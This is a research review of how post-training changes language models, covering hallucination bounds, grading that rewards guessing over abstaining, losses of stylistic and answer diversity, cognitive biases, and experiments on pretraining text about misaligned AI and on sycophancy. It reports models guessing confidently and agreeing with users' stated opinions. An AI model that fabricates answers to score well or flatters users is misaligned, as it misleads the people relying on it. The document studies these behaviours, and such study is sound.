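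Even for base models, the result depends on how investigators measure confidence. The base version of Gemma 3 27B had a calibration error of 0.10 when measured by the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, but 0.52 when measured by the confidence it stated as a percentage. The claim that base models are calibrated therefore applies to their probabilities, not to what they write about their own certainty.

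### Why a well-calibrated model makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala prove that calibration makes false statements unavoidable for arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. No rule connects these facts to others, so a model cannot work out one that it has not seen in its training text.

The proof uses a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If facts that appear exactly once make up 20% of a large random sample, then about 20% of further draws from the same source will be facts that the sample did not contain. A model that matches its source must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and false possibilities greatly outnumber true ones, so nearly all the new statements it generates will be false. Roughly,

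rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

The theorem also includes correction terms, which are small when the training sample is large and the possible falsehoods greatly outnumber the facts. It holds even if the training text contains no errors, but it does not cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that appear many times. Most published articles appear in several lists and indexes, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references. One possible explanation is a model's limited capacity to store titles.

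Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to other kinds of error by comparing text generation with a classification task called Is-It-Valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, which they assume contains only valid texts. The other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. To use a language model as the classifier, one labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any base model,

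err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the proportion of test items that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold of 1/|E| and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

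The bound comes from adding the model's errors above and below a probability threshold of 1/|E|. The errors that the classifier wrongly accepts are each above the threshold, so the model generates them at least as often as they occur in the error half of the test. The valid texts that the classifier wrongly rejects are below the threshold. The model gives texts below the threshold a total probability within δ of their total in the training distribution. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, and errors make up the rest.

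Suppose the classifier gets 15% of the items wrong, there are 364 false birthdays for each true one, and δ is 0.01. The model must then generate errors at least 0.30 − 0.003 − 0.01 of the time, or about 29%.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor and then renormalizing would lower the loss. A small δ is a weaker requirement than full calibration because it involves only one threshold.

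For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result and extend it to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms lower this bound to about 18%, minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, these terms exceed 90 percentage points, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The bound also assumes that the questions follow the same distribution as the training text, in which famous people come up more often than obscure ones.

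### What the theorem does not show

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors of this kind. The bound permits this because the model gives all its probability to a reply that is uncommon in the training text, which makes its δ very large. A model that only repeats its training text also makes no errors, but it gives no probability to the true statements it hasn't seen. If those make up 20% of the distribution, its δ is 0.2, which reduces the bound from the birthday example to zero. Both models predict new text badly. The theorem therefore concerns base models that fit their training distribution well, and it depends on that distribution containing many rarely mentioned facts.

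Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

But a model can't avoid false statements just by becoming less calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026) show this in *Innovation*, using Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Calibration implies innovation when many facts are missing from that data, and innovation leads to false statements with high probability whether or not the model is calibrated. If post-training makes a model more confident in an invented date, the model becomes less calibrated without becoming more truthful.

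This framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't apply when a model can work out an answer by reasoning. Some false statements also come from poor methods. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, spelled out the word and found one. Part of the difficulty is that a model receives the word in chunks, called tokens, and has to work out the letters. Other false statements repeat errors in the training text, and post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

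### Why false answers survive post-training

An assistant doesn't have to imitate the distribution of its training text, so post-training could teach it to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading methods discourage this. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so they may end up selecting for guessing.

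*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). For a penalty of 3 points, this threshold is 75%.

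To see how grading affects a developer's choices, the team tested a simple method of reducing errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated how errors and abstentions would count, the method improved every model's score at every penalty level. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

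The models also abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, which shows they could adjust to the stakes, but they did not adjust enough. Without the error-reducing method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

These results show that grading affects which methods look worthwhile, but they don't show that it caused the models to guess. A direct test would be to post-train copies of one base model under different grading rules and compare how often they abstain.

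*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) accepts the argument about incentives and further argues that standard training will continue to damage calibration until developers make calibration a main criterion of evaluation.

Other explanations don't involve public benchmarks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues' finding that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced false answers and later increased them. These causes could operate alongside the incentive to guess, but they call for different remedies, since changing a leaderboard would not correct a biased reward model.

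The two positions on calibration seem to conflict mostly because they define the word differently. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* treats the loss of calibration as a defect, while the 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues states that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Kalai and colleagues define calibration as a match between a model's output and its pretraining text. An assistant that says "I don't know" where a web page would give a date departs from that text, and is more reliable as a result. The other paper uses the word for a match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which an assistant could have while being poorly calibrated in the first sense.

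### Assigning a false answer to a stage

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The gap in the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but its failure to abstain comes from post-training, because that is when developers teach a model to follow instructions like this one.

The variety of dates matters too. If an assistant gave the same wrong date in 50 samples while its base model spread its answers over the year, post-training would also be responsible for the false confidence. Sampling both models repeatedly, with prompts that suit each of them, can therefore suggest where to look:

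| Pattern in the samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both models give many different wrong answers | Pretraining did not teach the fact, and post-training did not teach the assistant to abstain. |
| The base model's answers vary, but the assistant repeats one wrong answer | Pretraining did not teach the fact, and post-training added false confidence. |
| Both models repeat the same wrong answer | The training text repeats a falsehood, or both models use the same poor method. |
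| The base model is usually right, but the assistant is usually wrong | Post-training introduced the error or made the correct answer harder to bring out. |

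## How post-training changes style and variety

Calibration applies to answers that are right or wrong, but post-training also changes a model's probabilities for writing that can't be marked that way. It affects the model's style (the words and constructions it prefers) and its output diversity (how much its answers to one prompt differ from each other). These can change separately, so a model could imitate human prose well but tell the same story every time.

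### Continuing what a person wrote

Style depends heavily on genre, so an assistant's explanations would differ from human writing in general even if the assistant explained things exactly as people do. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by having models continue human texts. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, speech and film scripts. They gave six models the first passage and asked for about 500 more words in the same style, then compared each continuation with the human author's next passage.

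The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. Models sometimes refused or wrote too little, so 8,290 texts had usable continuations from all six. The team measured each passage on 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to describe kinds of writing. These include present participial clauses, as in "She crossed the room, smiling at the guests", and nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development".

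GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalisations at 2.1 times. It used the passive without a named agent about half as often as people did. The post-trained Llama models also used participial clauses and nominalisations more than people did, which makes prose dense and noun-heavy, whereas the Llama base models stayed close to human rates on most features. The larger models generally departed from human style in the same ways as the smaller ones.

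The team then trained a random forest, a standard type of classifier, to identify the source of a passage from these features alone. There were seven possible sources (people and the six models), and the classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same kind of model. It misclassified 4.2% of the models' passages as human and 9.8% of human passages as a model's.

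Distinguishing human writing from one model's writing at a time was easier. Random forests typically reached 93% to 98% accuracy, even when trained on one collection of texts and tested on another. A simpler classifier, which weighs each feature separately and adds up the results, did about as well on the post-trained models but reached only about 75% on the Llama base models, where guessing would give 50%. The base models' writing could therefore be distinguished from human writing, but much of the difference was in how its features combined, since each feature looked roughly normal on its own.

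The differences in vocabulary were even larger. The table shows three of each model's most overused words and how many times more often the model used them than people did.

| Model | Overused words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | camaraderie (162), tapestry (155), intricate (119) |
| GPT-4o Mini | camaraderie (171), tapestry (147), palpable (145) |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | unease (63), palpable (47), continuation (29) |
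| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | unease (101), continuation (52), palpable (48) |
| Llama 3 70B, base | bananas (31), paperback (30), bam (26) |
| Llama 3 8B, base | Deborah (52), Rambo (22), Matty (20) |

"Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations, across genres where a human writer would rarely use it. The base models' words look more like accidents. Base models sometimes get stuck in loops, and Llama 3 8B's count for "Deborah" comes largely from a single continuation that repeated the name 308 times. Among the post-trained models' words, "continuation" is also an artefact, because the Llama assistants inflated its count by sometimes opening with an announcement of "the continuation of the text".

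For Llama 3, this is good evidence that post-training produced the style, because the base and post-trained versions continued the same passages. It does not show which stage of post-training was responsible, because Meta released only the base and final models. For GPT-4o, the conclusion is an extrapolation, because outside researchers have no base version to test. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that different raters or tuning tasks may explain why GPT-4o and the Llama assistants differ, but the companies have not documented their methods well enough for anyone to check.

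### How far the result extends

In a later study, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used the same basic design with more models and a second language. They gave models the first 500 words of British English and Czech texts, and summarised style along broad dimensions, such as how narrative a text is or how much it relies on the reader knowing the situation. Human authors' style also shifts between the first and second parts of a text, so the team used the variation in that shift as the unit for measuring how far each model's style departed.

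In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human originals, with an average shift about as large as the drift within a single human text. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, particularly on a dimension where most other models made their references too explicit. Milička and colleagues value davinci-002 because its training data predates the spread of text written by earlier language models, whereas they cannot rule out such text in Llama's data. Llama's base model still scored better overall, so any assistant text in its pretraining data had not given it an assistant's style, at least when continuing human prose.

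Prompts explain part of the difference in style between assistants and people. The base models continued the text, but the post-trained models tended to summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it unless they had a system prompt with instructions to continue in the same style. When the team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under the short prompt, even though its weights were identical in both cases.

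The finding about base models is limited to English. Milička and colleagues found no base model that worked properly in Czech, because the candidates repeated fragments or drifted into English.

Examples in the prompt do not seem to restore a human style to post-trained models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven of them on five kinds of writing, with up to three human examples to imitate, and none reproduced the human distribution of linguistic features.

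Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that post-training does not move models further from human style. Mahapatra counted 24 markers, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "in conclusion", in 1,000 outputs from each model, and divided each marker's rate by its rate in a large sample of human text. In four pairs of models, the average ratio did not differ significantly between the base and post-trained versions.

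That conclusion is too strong. The average ratio rose from 8 to 105 in OLMo 1B, from 4 to 11 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 3 to 7 in Mistral 7B, and it fell slightly, from 12 to 11, in Llama 3.1 8B. The ratios of individual markers range from near zero to more than 2,000, so a test on 24 markers could easily miss a large effect. The human sample also mixed all kinds of documents, while the models wrote about assigned topics. As Mahapatra points out, expository writing contains more headings and lists than text in general, so part of each ratio is due to genre.

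In the same data, "delve into" was most inflated in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, at about 178 times the human rate, even though the phrase is often associated with assistants. This may be another accident of repetition, like "Deborah", but it is a reason to check the base model before attributing such a phrase to post-training.

Comparing older base models with newer assistants is less informative than comparing matched pairs. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles from a headline and the first three words. Post-trained models from around 2024 used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and word types than base models from 2023, while the newspaper's own writing barely changed. The older base models used a wider range of word types than the journalists did. But the two groups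 differed in size, training data and age as well as in post-training, and only the newer models were told to write like a professional journalist. Any of these differences could have caused the decline.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues studied output diversity in 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint prompts from 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and questions on contested topics, and collected 16 answers to every prompt. For the Think models, they removed the written-out reasoning and compared only the final answers.

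To measure semantic diversity, they used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the answers mean nearly the same thing. With K answers to a prompt, the diversity is

D = 1 − the average cosine similarity over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs

Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity of the 120 pairs that sixteen answers make. An average similarity of 0.9 gives a diversity of 0.1, and identical answers give 0. The team averaged diversity over prompts and then over tasks. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

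| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The first entry in the Instruct row is easy to misread because it compares Instruct with the base model, although Instruct's training started from Think's SFT checkpoint. Diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level at that checkpoint, and Instruct's own SFT raised it to 62%.

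The second round of SFT (Instruct) restored about two-fifths of the variety that the first (Think) had removed, even though both rounds used the same training objective. Think's example responses came from two reasoning models, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A model that learns to predict the answers of two similar teachers will also learn their narrow range. This is the study's best evidence that the loss of variety depends more on the training data than on fine-tuning as such.

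However, Instruct's data differed in more than the number of teachers. It also left out the reasoning traces and added examples of tool use, and almost any new training data might restore some variety to a narrowed model. An experiment that varied only the number of teachers would isolate its effect. Think and Instruct also finished only four points apart, so the data seem to have affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost by the end.

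The effect of DPO also varied. In the Instruct line, it cut the diversity of one-sentence news summaries from 0.282 to 0.083 but raised the diversity of answers to GSM8K's mathematics problems from 0.105 to 0.141. DPO barely changed Think's average diversity, probably because its outputs already had little variety.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety, because these models also changed much less in other ways. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They may have kept the base model's variety largely because training changed their behaviour so little overall.

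Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering narrowed Think's answers. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response so the model would answer directly. On most tasks this made no difference to diversity, and they conclude that the loss is in the weights, not the format. They add that variety returned "in no case", but their figures for summaries contradict this. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, with the judge preferring them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%.

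### Different words for the same story

A measure based on vocabulary would have missed most of this loss. On creative writing prompts, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 even though its wording became more varied, with a measure of distinct word sequences in its answers rising from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model's tendency to repeat itself may partly explain the low 0.23. Another measure, which estimates the effective number of different answers among the 16, fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

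The judge nevertheless preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. A reader who sees one story would probably agree, but a teacher who receives thirty from a class might first notice how similar they are.

On questions about contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. This is worrying if the lost answers represented different opinions, but the measure uses embeddings, which differ with tone and subject as well as opinion. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell which perspectives disappeared.

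### When less variety means fewer mistakes

Diversity among wrong answers is not worth preserving, so on six tasks where a program could check the results, the team also measured diversity among the correct answers only.

On GSM8K, the diversity of all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the drop in diversity therefore remained when only correct answers were counted, and the other 30% came from the model making fewer mistakes.

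The share of the loss that Karouzos and colleagues attribute to real narrowing varied greatly by task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, between 57% and 64% on the three mathematics tasks, and 38% and less than 10% on the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval. The order of the tasks is more reliable than these percentages. The GSM8K calculation above gives a figure outside the reported range, and the same calculation for MBPP gives about 65% rather than the reported 38%. The HumanEval figure also rests on few correct answers from the base model, whose accuracy is given as 1.6% in one set of results and 18% in another.

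Two opposing views of diversity loss can each be right about some tasks, since post-training mostly removed bad programs on HumanEval but mostly removed acceptable alternatives on IFEval. A model whose correct answers are all alike also gains less from trying a problem several times. Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so this method cannot separate the loss of bad answers from the loss of acceptable ones.

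### Predicting text that other people wrote

The narrowing has a counterpart in next-token prediction, the task base models were trained for. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 and OLMo base models, and assistants built from them, on nine collections of text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

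The assistants predicted text worse than their base models. This is unsurprising for web pages, since post-training rewards good answers rather than accurate predictions of web text. But the assistants were also worse at predicting conversations with assistants, including data of the kind used to train them. Even after the team trained both versions further on text from each collection, the assistants did not catch up. Longer retraining might close the gap, but post-training had done more than suppress an ability that remained intact.

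These models are old now, but the problem seems to remain. In the more recent work by Binz and colleagues, post-trained models were worse at predicting people's responses in experiments.

The assistants' greater certainty was mostly limited to text they had written themselves. On that text, they gave their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models on their own text. On human text, the assistants were slightly less certain than the base models.

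Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found stretches of text that recurred, in the same order, in many answers to the same prompt. On average, a quarter of the assistant's answers shared a passage about a sentence long. The base models' answers had much less in common, even though the team had adjusted the sampling so that the overall variety of short word sequences was similar for both kinds of model. The team proposes that the recurring passages help an assistant write long answers, perhaps by giving it fixed points to write towards, like the headings of an outline.

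They argue from this that a trade-off may be unavoidable. A system that acts towards a goal has to make its own future behaviour predictable, while a system that predicts other people's text has to preserve the real uncertainty in it. The argument is plausible, but the experiments show the trade-off only in a few models trained in similar ways, so they don't establish that every training method must produce it.

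### How repeated words are processed

Base and post-trained models also respond differently to a word they have already seen. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) used repetition priming, a method from psychology that measures how encountering a word affects later responses to it. They tested 15 models from five families, including seven base models. In one task, the models classified nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each of the 182 nouns appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between appearances.

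For each appearance, Ren and Wang took the log probability of the right answer minus the log probability of the wrong one, then subtracted the first appearance's value. A positive result means that repetition helped. By the fourth appearance, every base model had gained between 5.0 and 6.9. A gain of 5 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 150. How far apart the appearances were made no difference to the base models.

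Most post-trained models gained less from repetition, and in most of them the benefit faded as the gap between repetitions grew. In two, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, repetition made the right answer less likely. A second task, in which models completed sentences, produced a similar split, though repetition helped every post-trained model somewhat. Results for forty people who did the classification task fell between those of the two groups of models. Repetition made people faster, and the benefit faded with longer gaps, but repetition never slowed them down.

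The researchers also disabled the ten attention heads most closely tied to the effect. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In Llama 3's base model, this reduced the gain from 6.89 to 2.62, while disabling random heads reduced it only to 6.12. In the post-trained version, disabling the ten heads reduced the gain only from 2.05 to 1.97, so the effect relies on them much less in that version.

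Ren and Wang describe base models as processing repeated words automatically and post-trained models as re-evaluating them in context. Much of the evidence fits a simpler description, in which a base model finds the last appearance of a repeated word, such as "tiger", and copies the label beside it. A base model could do well this way because the prompt contained its earlier answers. When the team replaced those answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of their gain on repeated words, and most post-trained models did worse on repeated words than on new ones.

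The cause is also uncertain, because only the post-trained models received the prompts in a chat template. Ren and Wang varied the wording of the prompts and found that it did not explain the difference, but they did not test the base and post-trained versions of a model both with and without the template. They also did not separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

Post-trained models can appear either more or less likely than base models to copy grammar from the text they respond to, depending on the measure. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight matched pairs of base and post-trained models. In every pair, the post-trained model's output shared more grammatical structure with the text it was responding to than the base model's did. But it also shared more with unrelated text, because it contained more of the structures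 being counted. When the analysis held the amount of structure constant, the base models were more likely to reuse a construction they had just seen.

### Four dashes

A small study of punctuation shows how easy it is to conclude too much from a base-model comparison. Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of machine-written text. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, proposes that the habit comes from Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type that is common in training data and uses various kinds of dashes to mark boundaries. On this account, pretraining gives every model a latent tendency to use dashes for structure, which post-training amplifies or suppresses.

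Freeburg asked twelve post-trained models for essays on everyday topics and counted the dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while GPT-5.4 used 1.4 and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. Dash use therefore varies widely between language models, even those from the same company.

The evidence for the latent tendency comes from a single base model, Llama 3.1 8B. It produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and its post-trained version produced none in 9,241. The human essays averaged about 26 per 8,186 words. Any model trained on text that contains em dashes should produce a few.

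Even the difference between four dashes and zero is weak evidence that the two versions differ. If both used dashes at the same rate, there would be about a 5% chance of all four falling in the base model's share of the words. That calculation treats each dash as independent, but writers often use dashes in pairs, so the four could have come from two sentences. The study also didn't use prompts or light training to test whether the base model had a latent tendency to use dashes.

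The theory is also hard to refute because it can explain both an assistant that uses many dashes, by saying post-training amplified the tendency, and one that uses none, by saying post-training suppressed it. Freeburg acknowledges this and suggests testing models trained on text with little Markdown. The large differences between finished assistants are better established, but they don't show which stage is responsible either, because the assistants' pretraining data may also differ. A more direct test would compare the base and post-trained versions of an assistant that uses many dashes, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the base weights for their assistants.

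## Tracing a behaviour to a training stage: cognitive biases and sycophancy

Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it can show that post-training changed a behaviour, but not which stage changed it, whether repeating the training would have the same effect, or whether another base model would respond the same way. The table sets out a fuller procedure.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
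|---|---|---|
| Compare checkpoints from every stage | When the behaviour changed | Which part of that stage's data or method changed it |
| Repeat the training with other random seeds | How much the result varies by chance | What causes the differences that are larger than chance |
| Swap the fine-tuning data between two base models | Whether the behaviour follows the base model or the data | Which property of the base model matters |
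| Vary the pretraining data and keep post-training the same | Whether particular text causes the behaviour, and whether the effect survives | Whether that text explains the behaviour of other models |
| Look for the mechanism in both models | Whether post-training reuses parts that the base model already had | How often the behaviour occurs |

A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Few studies take more than one or two of these steps, partly because pretraining requires so much compute. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each of their base models, which are small by current standards.

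### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues used new seeds and swapped data to study 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, they ask the model what level of resources to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after first asking whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers in the two cases, scaled to between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model shows the expected bias, a negative score means it shows the opposite bias, and a score near zero means the added question made no consistent difference.

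The base models were Google's T5-11B and OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The table gives scores for these models and for the versions their developers had tuned. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
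| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Someone who compared only these checkpoints would conclude that tuning produced nearly all of the bias, but could not explain why it pushed the two models in opposite directions on valid arguments, because the models also differed in their instruction data. The OLMo team used Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, while Google used Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks.

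Itzhak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each base model on each dataset, with three seeds for every combination. Some biases were close to zero under one seed and much larger under another. Averaged over the three seeds, the scores correlated moderately with those of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5), so a bias score from a single training run is weak evidence about the training recipe.

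To compare whole patterns of bias, the team treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. The averages were closer for instruction data, at 1.24 for models trained on the same data and 1.28 for models trained on different data. The team also calculated silhouette scores, which range from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning tight, well-separated groups. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028 and random grouping scored 0.014. On the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, most OLMo models had negative scores and most T5 models had positive scores, whichever dataset they were trained on.

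The base model therefore predicted a tuned model's biases better than the instruction data did. It was still a weak predictor, since models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases. With the finer-grained scores for individual scenarios, grouping by instruction data also did better than chance (0.034, against 0.066 for grouping by base model), so the data had some effect of its own.

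### How a bias can depend on a base model that barely shows it

Both base models scored close to zero for belief bias on valid arguments, yet the choice of base model largely determined the direction of the bias after tuning. This can happen because a model scores zero if it judges every argument correctly, but also if it answers at random because it has not understood the task. Tuning can teach two models that answer at random to engage with the question, and their answers will then depend on what each learned about arguments and beliefs in pretraining. As in the invented two-by-two example, the effect of tuning depends on the base model.

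Itzhak and colleagues call the hidden tendency a "latent bias". They inferred it from the tuned models and did not measure it in the base models, so the two base models might contain nothing resembling a bias and simply generalise differently from the same examples. Finding the mechanism in both models could help decide between these explanations.

The experiment is also less conclusive about pretraining than its title, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, suggests. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, and any of these could make their tuned versions differ. The team used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. This lighter training may leave more of the base model's behaviour in place, though that is less of a worry because the result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral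 that other people had fully fine-tuned. The controlled part of the study covered only supervised training on instruction data, so it does not show that biases would also survive preference training or reinforcement learning.

### Changing the text about AI

Tice and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched base models by pretraining their own, which differed only in the text about AI systems they were trained on. Training on documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices both before and after identical post-training, which is direct evidence that pretraining text can affect an assistant's behaviour.

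The documents closely matched the test. For each of 2,671 test questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and made the better choice, and about as many in which it made the worse one. The good examples also improved behaviour on another 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, but the bad examples did not worsen it. On these questions, the base model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, as often as the ordinary model.

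The timing of the documents had only a small effect. In one version, the team trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining. A behaviour that investigators trace to "pretraining" may therefore come from its last 1%, which a developer could change without retraining the model from scratch.

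Spreading documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining left the post-trained model better behaved than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise bad behaviour gives post-training a clearer target to suppress. However, when they added the bad examples later in training, some of the increase in misaligned choices remained after post-training.

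The team could afford only one pretraining run for each condition, so the error bars show how much the results varied across eight versions of the prompt, not between runs. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but it could explain a difference of a few points. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which companies now use heavily and which might have erased more of the effect.

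### An early dispute about sycophancy

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether base models are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023, nostalgebraist ran one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy.

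In this kind of test, a user describes their background and views, then asks a question with two possible answers, one of which fits those views. A model that ignores the user's views should pick the matching answer about half the time. Perez and colleagues found that their largest base models very strongly preferred it, and suggested as an explanation that internet discussions are often between people who already agree. nostalgebraist found the result surprising, because nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant shares the user's opinion, and a well-calibrated model should be unsure. On questions about language research, OpenAI's base models matched the user a little over 50% of the time. Only two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, clearly sided with the user. An earlier tuned model, text-davinci-001, was much less sycophantic, so tuning did not always have this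 effect.

Readers of the new results suggested several reasons for the conflict, one being that the two analyses used different measures. Perez and colleagues had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more likely one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. A model that gave the agreeing answer a probability of 55% on every question would score 100% on the first measure and 55% on the second. nostalgebraist repeated the analysis with Perez and colleagues' measure and got much the same results as before.

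The prompts also differed. The original began the assistant's answer with "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. Restoring these words raised agreement in the base model davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered it in davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%. These changes are far too small to explain the conflict.

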